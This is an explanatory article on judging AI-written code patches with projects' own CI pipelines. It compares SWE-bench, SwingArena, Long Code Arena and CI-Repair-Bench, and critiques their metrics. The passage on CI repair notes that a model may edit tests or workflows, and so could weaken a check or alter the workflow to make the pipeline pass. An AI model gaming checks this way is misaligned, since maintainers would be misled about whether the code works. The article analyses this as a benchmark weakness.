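# Using a project's own continuous-integration pipeline to judge AI-written code changes

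## What a CI pipeline checks and how it becomes a verdict on a patch

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and checking every proposed change to a program before it joins the project's shared code. A developer who wants to fix a bug edits a separate copy of the files, then asks the project to accept the edits. GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, calls this request a pull request and the project's store of files and their history a repository. Opening a pull request starts programs on another computer that build the software with the edits, look for errors and run the project's tests. GitHub then shows a green tick or a red cross beside the change. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the purpose is to find errors sooner, so that developers have less code to search when something breaks.

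GitHub's own CI service is GitHub Actions. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (Saavedra, Mendes and Ferreira, 2025) estimates from a random sample of repository numbers that about 11 million public repositories used it in 2024. Some use it only for chores such as labelling new bug reports, but many have working checks that their developers wrote for their own use.

A benchmark for AI models that write code gives a model a real problem from a real repository and collects a patch, meaning a set of edits to the repository's files. To decide whether the patch is right, the benchmark can run it through the same checks the project already uses to screen human contributions and record the result.

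### One workflow, from trigger to tests

A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies what the CI service runs and when. The pipeline is all the workflows that apply to a change. The workflow below is for an imaginary Python library, and most of it follows GitHub's guide to testing Python projects.

```yaml
name: CI
on: pull_request
jobs:
  check:
    strategy:
      matrix:
        os: [ubuntu-24.04, windows-2025]
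        python: ["3.12", "3.13"]
    runs-on: ${{ matrix.os }}
    steps:
      - name: Fetch the code
        uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - name: Select Python
        uses: actions/setup-python@v5
        with:
          python-version: ${{ matrix.python }}
      - name: Install dependencies
        run: pip install -r requirements.txt
      - name: Build
        run: python -m build
      - name: Lint
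        run: ruff check .
      - name: Check formatting
        run: ruff format --diff .
        continue-on-error: true
      - name: Check types
        run: mypy src
      - name: Test
        run: pytest
```

Suppose a user reports that a library's date parser rejects 29 February 2024, a valid date. A model writes a patch, and someone opens a pull request with it.

The `on` line names the event that starts the workflow. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a `pull_request` workflow starts by default when someone opens or reopens a pull request or adds commits to it. GitHub provisionally merges the contributor's branch into the target branch, and the workflow tests the merged files. If the two branches conflict, no `pull_request` workflow runs until someone resolves the conflict. The verdict therefore applies to the patch combined with the target branch as it stood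 at the time of the merge.

A job is a part of a workflow that runs on one machine. This workflow defines a single job, `check`, which the matrix expands into four, one for each combination of operating system and Python version. A real project's matrix can be much larger. Saavedra and colleagues reproduce the test workflow of Flacoco, a Java tool for locating faults, whose matrix combines two Java versions, five compiler versions and three operating systems, so every push and every pull request triggers thirty jobs. Jobs run in parallel unless a `needs` line makes one wait for another. When one job in a matrix fails, GitHub by default cancels the others that are still running or waiting, so a patch that breaks only on Windows may leave the Linux jobs with no result.

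The `runs-on` line chooses the runner, the machine that executes a job. GitHub's hosted runners are mostly fresh virtual machines, simulated computers that exist for one job. The standard Linux runner for public repositories has four processors and 16 GB of memory. A project can also register its own machines as self-hosted runners. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes how a job reaches the runner. GitHub's service schedules the job and sends its steps to a listener program on the runner. The runner then starts a worker process that runs the steps in order. The runner also receives a temporary credential for the repository, which expires when the job ends.

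Each step is either a command (`run`) or an action (`uses`), a reusable component that often comes from another repository. Each step runs in its own process, but all the steps in a job share a disk, so the tests can use what an earlier step installed. In the example, `actions/checkout` copies the merged files onto the runner, and `actions/setup-python` finds the requested Python version in the runner's cache or downloads it if it isn't there. The next command installs the library's dependencies and the checking tools, normally fetching them over the network. `python -m build` then packs the library into the form that users install. In a compiled language, the compiler would reject invalid code at this step.

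The remaining commands look for faults. Ruff, a linter, reads the source code without running it and reports style violations and likely mistakes, such as an unused import. Mypy, a type checker, also works without running the program and looks for mismatched types, such as text passed to a function that expects a number. Only pytest runs the library's code, using small programs that call its functions and compare the results with what the developers expect.

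Pipelines check different things in different projects, so what a green result guarantees depends on the repository. The pipeline in ooai-promptdb's *CI and workflow overview* runs Ruff, Mypy, pytest and a strict documentation build. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) reproduces a workflow from the Excalidraw project that measures the size of the finished package. A patch could fix the reported bug correctly and still fail because of a broken link in the documentation or a few extra kilobytes in the package.

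### From exit codes to green or red

The pipeline bases its verdict on a crude signal, the exit code, which is a whole number that each command returns when it finishes. GitHub's *Setting exit codes for actions* defines zero as success and any other number as failure. A failed step normally fails its job and prevents the job's later steps from running. In the example, the linter runs before the tests, so an unused import fails the job before pytest starts, and the log contains no evidence about whether the date parser works.

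Workflow authors can exempt a step from the rule. The formatting step in the example has `continue-on-error: true`, which lets the job pass even if that step fails. Projects use this setting for checks they want to pass eventually but do not yet enforce.

The rule can also give the wrong result by accident. Developers often write `pytest | tee log.txt`, which shows the test output and saves a copy. The shell normally returns the exit code of the last program in the chain, here `tee`, which succeeds as long as it can write the file. GitHub's default Linux shell settings keep this behaviour, so the step can pass while tests fail. If the workflow explicitly names `bash` as its shell, GitHub turns on an option that makes the step fail when the tests do.

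GitHub's *Status checks* lists eight possible conclusions for a completed check, including success, failure, cancelled, timed out, neutral and skipped. A project can require certain checks on a protected branch, and nobody can then merge a pull request until those checks pass. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* counts skipped and neutral results as passing, along with success. If a build job fails, GitHub skips the test job that depends on it and reports the skipped job as a success, so anyone who reads only the test job's status will miss the failure. But if a workflow never starts because its path filter excludes the changed files, its checks stay pending, and they block the merge if the project requires them.

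A benchmark that uses a project's CI pipeline must decide how to treat cancelled matrix jobs and time-outs, and whether a failed optional check counts against the patch. GitHub's merge rules offer one set of answers, but maintainers who use those rules can also read the log and apply their own judgement.

### The pipeline as an oracle

In software testing research, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour, or a patch, is correct. Despite its name, an oracle can be wrong, either by passing an incorrect patch (a false acceptance) or by failing a correct one (a false rejection).

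The date parser illustrates both. Suppose the model's patch makes the parser accept 29 February in every year, including non-leap years such as 2023. If no test covers such a date, every job passes and the pipeline accepts a wrong patch. Another patch might handle leap years correctly but fail the linter because of an unused import. Whether that is a false rejection depends on what "right" means. Someone who asks only whether the bug is gone will call it a false rejection, while a maintainer who wants code that is ready to merge may consider the rejection correct. Much of the disagreement about CI verdicts comes from this choice of definition.

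Measuring an oracle's errors requires a more reliable judgement to compare it with. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, did this for a different oracle, a scanner that looks for security weaknesses in workflow files. Two of the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen files by hand and found that 96.8% of the scanner's reports were real weaknesses and that it caught 99.1% of the weaknesses present. Doing this for patches is harder, since someone has to understand each bug well enough to recognise when the tests give the wrong verdict.

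Even modest error rates distort a benchmark score, and the direction depends on the model. Let *p* be the share of a model's patches that are right, *r* the share of right patches that the oracle fails, and *a* the share of wrong patches that it passes. The measured success rate is then

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If an oracle rejects 10% of right patches and accepts 10% of wrong ones, *r* and *a* are both 0.1. A weak model that gets 20% of its patches right then scores 26%, which is six points too high, and nearly a third of its passing patches are wrong. A strong model that gets 80% right scores 74%, which is six points too low.

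Passing the pipeline doesn't always show that a patch fixed a bug. The existing checks have often missed a bug that users report, so a patch that changes nothing would pass too. A benchmark can address this by adding tests that fail while the bug is present, or by starting from changes that already fail the pipeline.

### The common alternative: SWE-bench's selected tests

The best-known benchmarks of this kind add such tests but leave out the rest of the pipeline. To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of each pull request, and discarded any case where no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

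Each task comes with a reference fix, which is the change the project's developers made for the same problem, and two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after it, and catch damage to features that already worked. A patch resolves the task only if it applies cleanly to the code and every test in both sets passes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the model does not see the tests. Jimenez and colleagues found that 40% of tasks have at least two fail-to-pass tests, and that the median task runs 51 further tests to check existing behaviour.

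Later benchmarks have mostly kept the rule and changed the tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked by hand, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes a Java counterpart that runs its tests through the build tools Maven and Gradle. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions with images and versions with longer tasks, including SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended after the company stopped evaluating models on SWE-bench Verified.

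The tests usually run in a container, an isolated process with its own file system, which starts from a stored file system called an image. Preparing an image for every task is laborious. *SWE-Factory* (2025) uses a group of AI agents to do this, and they produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues, at about four and a half cents each. It also reads test results from exit codes, as GitHub does. A manual review of 2,085 test logs found no errors in these readings, but it confirmed only that the tests passed or failed as recorded, not that the patches were correct.

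Under this rule, the patch with the unused import would count as a success because no linter runs. The result also doesn't show whether the code passes the type checker or works on an operating system other than the container's.

### Four views of what should count

Benchmark builders who want more of the pipeline than SWE-bench uses disagree about where to run it and how far to trust it. Four views compete:

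- Run the whole pipeline locally. The project's complete workflows supply the verdict, and containers on the benchmark's own computers stand in for GitHub's runners. SwingArena takes this approach with act, an open-source program that runs GitHub Actions workflows in Docker containers.
- Run the pipeline on GitHub's own machines. Here the verdict comes from the service the developers themselves use, on hosted runners, as in CI-Repair-Bench.
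- Freeze the pipeline into an offline test environment. GitBug-Actions, for example, uses the project's workflow to set up the software once and then saves the result as an image, so that later test runs need no network.
- Treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient. A red pipeline rules a patch out, while a green one only admits it to further scrutiny, such as stronger tests or a human reviewer.

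## The case for running the whole pipeline in local containers

A maintainer who reviews a pull request needs the code to fix the bug, build, satisfy the linter, pass any security scan and leave the rest of the program working. In *SwingArena*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue that a benchmark should hold AI models to the same standard. They call a passing unit test a threshold "far beneath the expectations of professional software development" and think it is better to ask whether a model's code is "able to pass a full CI pipeline and peer review".

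A project's workflow files already specify which compiler to install, which packages to fetch, which style rules apply and which commands run the tests. A benchmark that runs those files can therefore judge patches with the project's own standards and tools, in any programming language. Extending SWE-bench to new languages, by contrast, often means setting up Docker containers by hand, as Xu and colleagues point out. By running the workflows on their own computers, the benchmark's builders can also test many patches side by side, each in its own container, so that one patch cannot damage the environment in which the next one runs.

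Xu and colleagues deliberately chose readiness to merge from the two meanings of a "right" patch. Their system is the fullest attempt so far to measure that readiness with `act`.

### From merged pull requests to 400 tasks

Xu and colleagues searched GitHub for popular repositories in C++, Python, Rust and Go, using star counts as a rough sign of quality. They then collected pull requests from these repositories that were linked to a reported issue. They used the issue as the problem statement and the developers' change as the reference fix.

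They then kept only the pull requests that had passed all their CI checks. If the developers' own fix fails the pipeline, a model's failure on the same task is not evidence about the model's ability. The filter also biases the sample towards projects with well-maintained pipelines, so the results may not apply to projects whose checks often fail because of problems nobody has fixed.

The language model Grok-3-beta then rated each problem statement for clarity, from 0 to 3, and for difficulty, from 0 to 1. It had to give reasons for its ratings, and twelve human annotators, mostly doctoral students in computer science, confirmed or corrected them. The process produced about 2,300 pairs of issues and pull requests. Xu and colleagues set aside 400 of them for evaluation, 100 in each language, and used a sample of 100 for smaller experiments on parts of the system.

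Nearly all the rated problems have a clarity score of 2, from 93.7% in Go to 97.1% in Python. The rating instructions define a 2 as a clear statement with minor details missing, such as an unspecified edge case. This omission matters because in SwingArena a second model writes tests for edge cases.

### How a patch goes through act

According to its README, the *Swing-Bench* software (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) copies the repository into a separate working directory, applies the patch and calls act. For each job in the workflow, act starts a container and runs the job's steps inside it. The software then records what passed and what failed.

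Xu and colleagues print part of a log from Ollama, a program for running language models locally. In the log, act downloads an Ubuntu image, installs the Go language, checks that the files produced by `go generate` match those in the repository, and then runs the tests. SWE-bench's selected tests would leave out the `go generate` check, but a contributor who forgot to update those files would fail the real project's CI.

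Before judging a model, SwingArena runs the pipeline on the unpatched code and on the reference fix. If the reference fix fails inside the container, the replay is faulty and no patch can be judged fairly on that task. Users of *Swing-Bench* can repeat this check by submitting the reference fixes instead of a model's patches.

Xu and colleagues describe the local run as "preserving the exact logic, dependencies, and toolchains used by human developers", but their own materials support a weaker claim. They say the system uses pinned images, which would mean that every run starts from an identical file system. But the Ollama log shows act fetching an image tagged `full-latest`, with a setting that forces a new download. That tag points to whichever version the image's maintainers published last, so two runs some months apart can start from different software. The same log shows Go packages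 being downloaded during the run.

Several settings in *Swing-Bench* also let users run less than the whole pipeline, or a changed version of it:

- A matrix filter restricts a workflow to chosen combinations. The README's example has three operating systems and five Python versions, and the filter cuts its fifteen jobs to one. By default the filter is off, though act's Linux containers cannot stand in for Windows or macOS machines in any case.
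- An image override replaces a container image that a workflow asks for. Some slim images lack common tools such as `curl`, and a job that needs one then fails whatever the patch contains.
- For Rust projects, users can swap act for Cargo, the language's build and test tool. The verdict then comes from Cargo's tests, and the project's other checks drop out.
- The time limit is ten minutes per task in the standard evaluation command, and two hours per job in the mode where two models compete. A slow pipeline could therefore time out in one mode and finish in the other.

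These settings are all reasonable, since someone debugging a patch does not want to wait for fifteen jobs. But two groups that both report SwingArena results may have run different checks, so a reader needs to know the settings before comparing their scores.

The README recommends a machine with eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 120 GB of free disk space. Xu and colleagues list the computing power required as one of the system's main limitations and say it could restrict how many models and tasks anyone can test. A single task from Pipenv, a Python packaging tool, has 22 CI jobs. If each contest between two models needs three pipeline runs (the patch alone, the new test with the reference fix, and the patch with the new test), sixteen pairings of models on 400 tasks require about 19,000 runs, not counting repeat attempts.

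### The submitter and the reviewer

Because a project's existing checks often miss the reported bug, SwingArena has a second model write new tests. One model, the submitter, uses the issue and some code excerpts to write a patch. The other, the reviewer, receives the same material plus the patch and writes tests meant to break the patch. The models then swap roles. Xu and colleagues call one such round a battle.

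The earlier patch makes the date parser accept 29 February in every year. A good reviewer would catch this by adding a test that the parser rejects 29 February 2023. The reference fix passes this test but the patch doesn't, so the patch's pipeline run fails.

The submitter scores +1 if its patch passes everything, including the reviewer's test, and −1 if anything fails. The reviewer scores +1 if its test makes the patch fail, and −1 if the test fails on the reference fix. Without that penalty, a reviewer could win every battle with a test that no program can pass.

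The conference version of *SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions a reviewer's test must meet. The test must compile, pass with the reference fix, and follow the project's style rules. It may not change production code or existing tests, may add only a limited number of lines, and must avoid anything that could vary between runs. If a test breaks any of these rules, SwingArena discards it and the reviewer loses its reward.

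These rules remove tests that contradict the reference fix, but they let through tests that are too narrow and measure how closely a patch resembles that fix. Suppose the developers' fix reports "invalid date" for 29 February 2023, and the reviewer's test requires exactly those words. A patch that reports "no such day" would fail, even though it handles leap years just as well. The issue never specified the wording, and the annotators rated most of the issues as leaving some detail of this kind open.

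The paper's pseudocode also differs from its prose. In the pseudocode, a submitter whose patch fails the existing checks loses a point, but the procedure still runs the patch together with the reviewer's test. That run fails too, because the patch was already failing, so the reviewer gains a point even if its test had nothing to do with the failure. The pseudocode also deducts a point from a reviewer whose test exposes no meaningful flaw, so a reviewer given a correct patch would lose a point however good its test was.

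Xu and colleagues illustrate the protocol with an Ollama issue. When a user asks for a model that does not exist, the program prints its "not found" error twice. The submitter's printed edits include a change to the code for a different message, which warns that a model may be incompatible with the installed version of Ollama. The reviewer describes its first test as checking that the error appears only once, but the test only compares the wording of that other message. Both models misread the problem in the same way, and nothing in the pipeline corrected them. The log printed with the example ends with a successful job.

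### Whether the developers' own new tests run

SWE-bench avoids depending on a second model by using the tests that the developers wrote for the fix. SwingArena has these tests too. According to *Swing-Bench*, all 100 tasks in its default public dataset include them, and the run that validates a reference fix applies both the fix and the developers' test changes. For a model's patch, however, the README lists only the patch. The paper likewise defines a submitter's success by the repository's existing checks and the reviewer's test, and mentions no others. By both descriptions, the developers' new tests are used to validate the task but not to judge the model.

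If that is right, the existing checks mostly test whether a patch breaks something, and an empty patch should pass them. Only the reviewer's test can then show whether the patch fixes the bug, and when SwingArena rejects that test, the pipeline can't show whether the bug is fixed. The empty patch's score is therefore an important baseline, because a model that passes the existing checks 60% of the time would be doing worse than one that submitted no changes.

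### Four measures of success

Xu and colleagues report four rates based on the "check", which they define as the smallest unit of logic in a CI run. A check could be a job, a step or a single test.

- The submitter pass rate is the share of patches that pass the repository's existing checks, without the reviewer's test. The paper introduces it as a kind of "CI pass rate", which it defines as the share of checks that pass in a run, so the submitter pass rate could also be an average over checks.
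- The reviewer pass rate is the share of the reviewer's tests that pass with the reference fix. It measures whether the tests are valid, and a high value does not show that they catch anything.
- The win rate is the share of battles in which the patch passes every check, including the reviewer's test, and matches the results of the reference fix.
- Best@3 is the share of tasks on which the model produces, within three attempts, a patch that passes both the existing checks and the valid reviewer tests.

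Suppose a patch passes nine of ten existing checks, failing only the linter. It contributes 0 to the submitter pass rate if that rate counts whole patches, or 0.9 if it averages over checks. Either way, the battle is not a win, because a win requires passing every check. The attempt also fails under Best@3, but the task still counts as solved if either of the model's other two attempts passes every check. The patch's result does not affect the reviewer pass rate, which depends only on the reviewer's test and the reference fix.

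The two readings of the submitter pass rate can give very different numbers. A patch that breaks one of a thousand tests scores 0.999 if the rate counts each test as a check, and 0 if it counts whole patches. SWE-bench's all-or-nothing rule is closer to counting whole patches.

### Results for four models from 2024

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all long since superseded. Each model played against itself and the other three, which makes sixteen pairings. The table gives each model's lowest and highest values, as reviewer in the second column and as submitter in the others.

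| Model | Reviewer pass rate | Submitter pass rate | Win rate | Best@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60–0.71 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.61–0.70 | 0.55–0.66 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.59 |

All four models did best on C++, with Best@3 scores of 0.63 or 0.64. DeepSeek-V3 led on Go and Rust, and Gemini 2.0 led on Python. Overall, DeepSeek-V3 finished first and Claude 3.5 last, but the gap of four percentage points is weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was better. The standard error is about 2.5 points for a rate near 0.57 on 400 tasks, and about five points on the 100 tasks for a single language.

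As reviewers, these models often failed to write a valid test. Depending on the pairing, 28% to 41% of their tests failed on the reference fix. In those battles, the reviewer had misunderstood the problem or written code that did not work, so its test could not be used to judge the patch.

From these results, Xu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that GPT-4o excelled at "aggressive patch generation", while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 put correctness first. They cited GPT-4o's win rates of at least 0.90 as a submitter and described the other two models' rates as slightly lower. In their table, however, the other two models' rates are slightly higher on average. Across the four reviewers, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 both average about 0.95, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 average 0.94. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer compares named models and reports only "differing behavioral tendencies".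 It also changes the claim that the system "closely mirrors" real development to "approximates".

GPT-4o's submitter pass rate is 0.68 when it reviews its own patches and 0.55 with every other reviewer, a difference of about 52 patches in 400. A model's rate should be nearly the same whoever reviews it, because the rate excludes the reviewer's test by definition, and Xu and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero so that the same prompt would produce the same output. Feedback from earlier rounds might have changed later patches, and flaky checks might have changed some verdicts, but neither obviously explains why a model would do so much better when it reviews its own patches.

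### Win rates that the definitions rule out

A more serious problem is that the win rate and the submitter pass rate are inconsistent. When GPT-4o played against itself, it had a win rate of 0.97 and a submitter pass rate of 0.68. But a win requires the patch to pass every check, so the submitter pass rate must be at least 0.97. This holds whether that rate counts whole patches or averages over checks, since a winning patch counts as 1 either way.

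All sixteen pairings break this rule, as do the eight pairings of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that Xu and colleagues report in a second table. That table also has a labelling problem, because in all four rows where a model is paired with itself, the reviewer column names some other model.

The Best@3 results support the same conclusion. In an experiment on C++ tasks with a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Xu and colleagues report a win rate of 0.84 and a Best@3 of 0.42. Three attempts judged by roughly the same standard should succeed at least as often as one, but here they succeed half as often.

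In all sixteen pairings of the main table, the win rate equals one minus the difference between the reviewer pass rate and the submitter pass rate. For GPT-4o against itself, the difference is 0.71 − 0.68 = 0.03, so the win rate is 0.97. For Claude 3.5 against itself, both rates are 0.62, so the win rate is a perfect 1.00 even though 38% of the submitter's patches or checks fail. The win rate also rises when the reviewer writes more invalid tests, which is the opposite of what a measure of good patches should do.

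The formula would make sense if a "win" meant only that the patch and the reference fix got the same result, including when both failed, but the paper's definition also requires the patch to pass. Under the looser definition, the share of matching results would be exactly one minus the difference between the two rates, provided the reference fix passed in every battle where the patch passed. This reading also fails to explain the second table, where only one of the eight rows fits the formula. In one of the other rows, Qwen2.5-14B submits against DeepSeek as reviewer, with a reviewer pass rate of 0.62 and a submitter pass rate of 0.54. The results must then differ in at least 8% of battles and match in at most 92%, but the reported win rate is 0.95.

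Another possible explanation is that some wins came from a language model's opinion rather than a pipeline run. The paper's appendix includes prompts for a model to read a patch and decide whether it passes a test and whether it is functionally equivalent to the reference fix. The README of *Swing-Bench* does not make clear whether these judgements entered the win rate, since it says only that the statistics script calculates "pass rates and success metrics". Because the discrepancy remains unexplained, the win rates cannot be used as evidence about the models or the method. The submitter pass rate and Best@3 are compatible with each other, and both suggest that these models produced a passing patch for somewhat more than half of the tasks.

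### Why patches failed, and why some passed

Xu and colleagues sorted 100 failures into four groups of 31, 19, 24 and 26. They attribute the last group to retrieval, the part of the system that chooses which code the models see, but elsewhere in the paper they put retrieval's share at about 15%.

Retrieval is necessary because a repository can be far too large for a model's prompt. SwingArena first ranks the files by how many words they share with the issue, using the standard search formula BM25. It splits the top five files into functions, classes and smaller blocks, then ranks those pieces with CodeBERT, a small model that turns text and code into vectors for comparison. Up to 16 pieces go into the prompt, and the model writes its edits without running any code. In the Ollama example, the issue was a duplicated error message, but the top-ranked piece came from an unrelated library for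 loading images.

In the experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this system raised Best@3 in all four languages, by amounts ranging from 0.02 in Python to 0.09 in Rust. These gains are small for a sample of 25 tasks per language, where one task is worth 0.04.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often retrieval finds the file that the reference fix changed. BM25 ranked it in the top ten results for 20.7% of queries. The best method, which searched whole classes, did so for 48.7%, but the classes were often too long for the prompt. These figures should be read with some caution because all four methods compared have a lower hit rate for the top twenty results than for the top ten. That is impossible if both rates cover the same queries, since the top twenty include the top ten.

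Even as rough estimates, the hit rates seem too low to fit the pass rates. If BM25 finds the right file in its top ten only a fifth of the time, and SwingArena gives the models only the top five, then in about four out of five tasks the models never saw the file that the developers changed. Yet more than half of the patches passed the existing checks. A few of those may be good fixes in some other file, but most probably missed the bug and broke nothing, as the edit to Ollama's unrelated error message seems to have done.

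## The case for running the pipeline on GitHub's own machines

SwingArena's verdicts depend on how well act imitates GitHub's service. A benchmark can avoid this dependence by testing each patch on GitHub itself. The benchmark's builders keep a fork, or copy, of the repository under an account they control. They push the patched files to a new branch of the fork, GitHub runs the workflow on its hosted runners, and the benchmark downloads the result.

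GitHub decides which of a pipeline's jobs start, in what order and on which machines, and a local program such as act has to reproduce all those decisions to produce the same result. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) reports that its hosted runs cover jobs that depend on each other, paths that run only under certain conditions, repeated runs in different environments, and workflows that call other workflows. A public dataset of failed pipelines, *lca ci builds repair*, includes an example from Sanic, a Python web framework. A condition in Sanic's test workflow skips the tests while a pull request is a draft. Otherwise, a matrix creates 22 jobs with different Python versions and test settings. Four of them run on Windows, which act's Linux containers can't replace.

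Muna and colleagues also want a benchmark to include failures that have little to do with the program's logic, such as a conflict between two packages or a system library missing from the runner. SWE-bench's containers leave most of these out because someone has already got the software installed and running before the model starts.

A fork has no access to the original project's passwords, tokens or self-hosted runners, so builders of hosted benchmarks discard workflows that need them. The builders also start each workflow by pushing to a branch, so it tests only that branch, rather than the result of merging it.

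### Long Code Arena's 77 broken builds

*Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) is an early hosted benchmark from JetBrains Research and Delft University of Technology. It has six tasks for models that read large amounts of code, one of which is to repair a failed CI run. The model receives a Python repository as it stood at a failing commit (a saved set of edits) and the log of the failed step, and must change the files so that the workflow passes.

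The team collected the failures in December 2023 from the 100 largest Python repositories in its collection. It searched each project's history for pairs of runs in which a failure was followed directly by a success of the same workflow on the same branch. The search went back only 90 days because GitHub deletes older logs. The team dropped runs longer than ten minutes, workflows that mention a token or a secret, and fixes that touch anything besides code and documentation. No repository could contribute more than 27 pairs.

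This produced 336 pairs, and later checks removed most of them:

- A human assessor kept the 210 pairs whose logs contained enough information for a repair.
- The team ran both commits of each pair on GitHub again. In 144 pairs, the first commit still failed and the second still passed.
- Six months later the team repeated the runs, and only 77 pairs still behaved as expected.

Nearly half of the tasks that had worked stopped working within six months, although nobody had changed the code. Bogomolov and colleagues attribute this to new versions of libraries that the projects had not pinned, connection problems, and missing remote files or certificates. This is a serious objection to hosted execution, because a hosted run uses GitHub's service as it is that day, and the developers' fix may date from a time when the runners and packages were different.

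The published dataset limits how much the software environment can change between runs. In the workflows that *lca ci builds repair* shows in full, an extra program runs beside each job and serves Python packages as they stood on a chosen date. For a commit from 10 January 2024, for instance, the job installs the packages available that day. The runner's operating system can still change because these workflows specify `ubuntu-latest`, and the extra program was never part of the project's own workflow.

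To score a model, the benchmark deletes every workflow file except the one that failed, pushes the model's version to a fork, and waits for GitHub's result. The score is the share of builds that pass. The forks belong to a separate GitHub organisation, which users of the benchmark must ask to join.

Bogomolov and colleagues tried to limit trivial tasks by discarding most runs with the names of common formatting and linting tools in their titles. Even so, 35 of the 77 final tasks are pure formatting problems. Another 14 are local errors or typing problems, and 28 require knowledge of other files in the repository.

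GPT-3.5 repaired 16.9% of the builds and GPT-4 repaired 15.6%, a difference of one build. The open-weight models managed between 3.9% and 9.1%. All of the models had considerable help, because the prompt contained the exact blocks of code that the developers had changed and seven lines of the log around the first appearance of the word "error". These models are long obsolete, and a benchmark of only 77 tasks could not have separated them much better.

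### How repairing a pipeline differs from resolving an issue

A CI repair task starts from a failing pipeline and its log, whereas SWE-bench and SwingArena start from a user's report about a program whose checks may all pass. Because the unpatched code always fails the pipeline, an empty patch scores zero and nobody has to write new tests.

The model only has to make the pipeline pass, which is a narrower goal than making the code correct. Suppose a developer's patch for a date parser still accepts 29 February in non-leap years and also contains an unused import. If the linter stops the pipeline because of the import and no test covers those dates, the repair task is to delete the import. A model that does so gets full credit, even though the parser still accepts invalid dates.

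SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, whereas in a CI repair task the tests are part of the repository that the model may edit, and sometimes they are what needs repair. Sanic's developers, for example, got their failing job to pass by rewriting a faulty test. Being able to edit the repository also lets a model weaken a check or change the workflow itself.

A repair can range from reordering one import to coordinating changes across several files, and each counts as one success. Repairing 30% of failing pipelines therefore does not mean that a model can resolve 30% of reported issues, or that it would do worse than a model with a higher score on SWE-bench.

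### How CI-Repair-Bench turns two commits into a task

Muna and colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal published a much larger benchmark of the same kind in April 2026. It contains 567 failures from 103 Python repositories, each of which had at least 1,000 stars and forks and was active in early 2025. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, accounts for 84 of the failures, and the six most frequent projects account for 44% of them, so a model that happens to handle those projects' pipelines well gains a noticeable advantage.

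For each failing commit, the team looked for the next commit on the same branch where the same workflow passed. The two commits had to differ in at least one Python file. The team then removed workflows for publishing or deployment, workflows that a fork cannot run, and cases with unstable results.

At least part of the benchmark is older than the 2025 search. The first ten entries in the published dataset, *ci repair bench*, are the same commit pairs as the first ten in *lca ci builds repair*, and they date from November 2023 to January 2024. Because of this overlap, results on the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

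A passing commit often contains work unrelated to the failure, such as a new feature or an updated document. Muna and colleagues used the failed logs to pick out the relevant changes. They applied these to the failing commit step by step, reran the workflow, and kept the smallest set that made it pass. In one entry, from Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, a formatting check had failed. The developers had reordered imports, corrected spacing and changed an example in a README file, but the benchmark's fix leaves out the README change.

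The reduction is less thorough elsewhere. The fix for Sanic still changes the package's version number, which has no obvious connection with the failing test. In at least six of the ten entries that the two datasets share, *ci repair bench* also stores the fix backwards compared with *lca ci builds repair*. Sanic's goes from version 23.12.1 to 23.12.0 and brings the faulty test back. This doesn't change any model's repair rate, because whether a patch passes depends only on the workflow run. But anyone who wants to confirm that the reference fixes work has to reverse these first.

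Running a full matrix for every patch would take a lot of machine time. Muna and colleagues keep only the failing workflow, set it to run on a push, and remove steps that publish or release something. They also cut combinations of operating system and Python version that they consider duplicates. They leave the commands that install, build, analyse and test the software unchanged.

To check that these cuts are harmless, they run the developers' fix under the simplified workflow and keep the task only if the result matches the original one. They also run the failing commit and the reduced fix, and discard any task where the results are inconsistent. These runs catch a simplification that breaks the workflow or removes the check that failed, but they cannot show that the two workflows would give the same result on other patches. For example, a model's patch might repair the failing Linux job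 but break the program on Windows, and a simplified workflow without the Windows job would accept it even though the full matrix would reject it.

In the part of Sanic's simplified workflow that *ci repair bench* displays, the condition about draft pull requests is gone and every job has "Linux" in its name. Little is lost here, because the original workflow ignored errors in its Windows jobs. But conditions and repeated environments are among the main reasons Muna and colleagues give for using GitHub's service, and their simplification removes some of them, so their description of the benchmark as full re-execution "under original workflows" is too strong.

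A repair counts as successful only if every job in the simplified workflow passes. It counts as a failure if the patch does not apply to the code or the workflow never starts. A project's own merge rules can be more lenient.

### What four inexpensive models repaired

Muna and colleagues tested the benchmark with a three-stage repair system. A language model first reads the log in pieces and summarizes the failure. It then searches recently changed files for the lines responsible. Finally, it writes a patch or, if a formatter or linter reported the failure, gives the commands to install and run that tool. Each model gets one attempt per failure and receives no pipeline results before submitting.

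The table shows the results. The paper gives the number of passing patches only for GPT-5-mini, and the other three counts are calculated from the percentages it reports.

| Model | Patches applied | Patches that passed | Share of 567 failures repaired | Share of applied patches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
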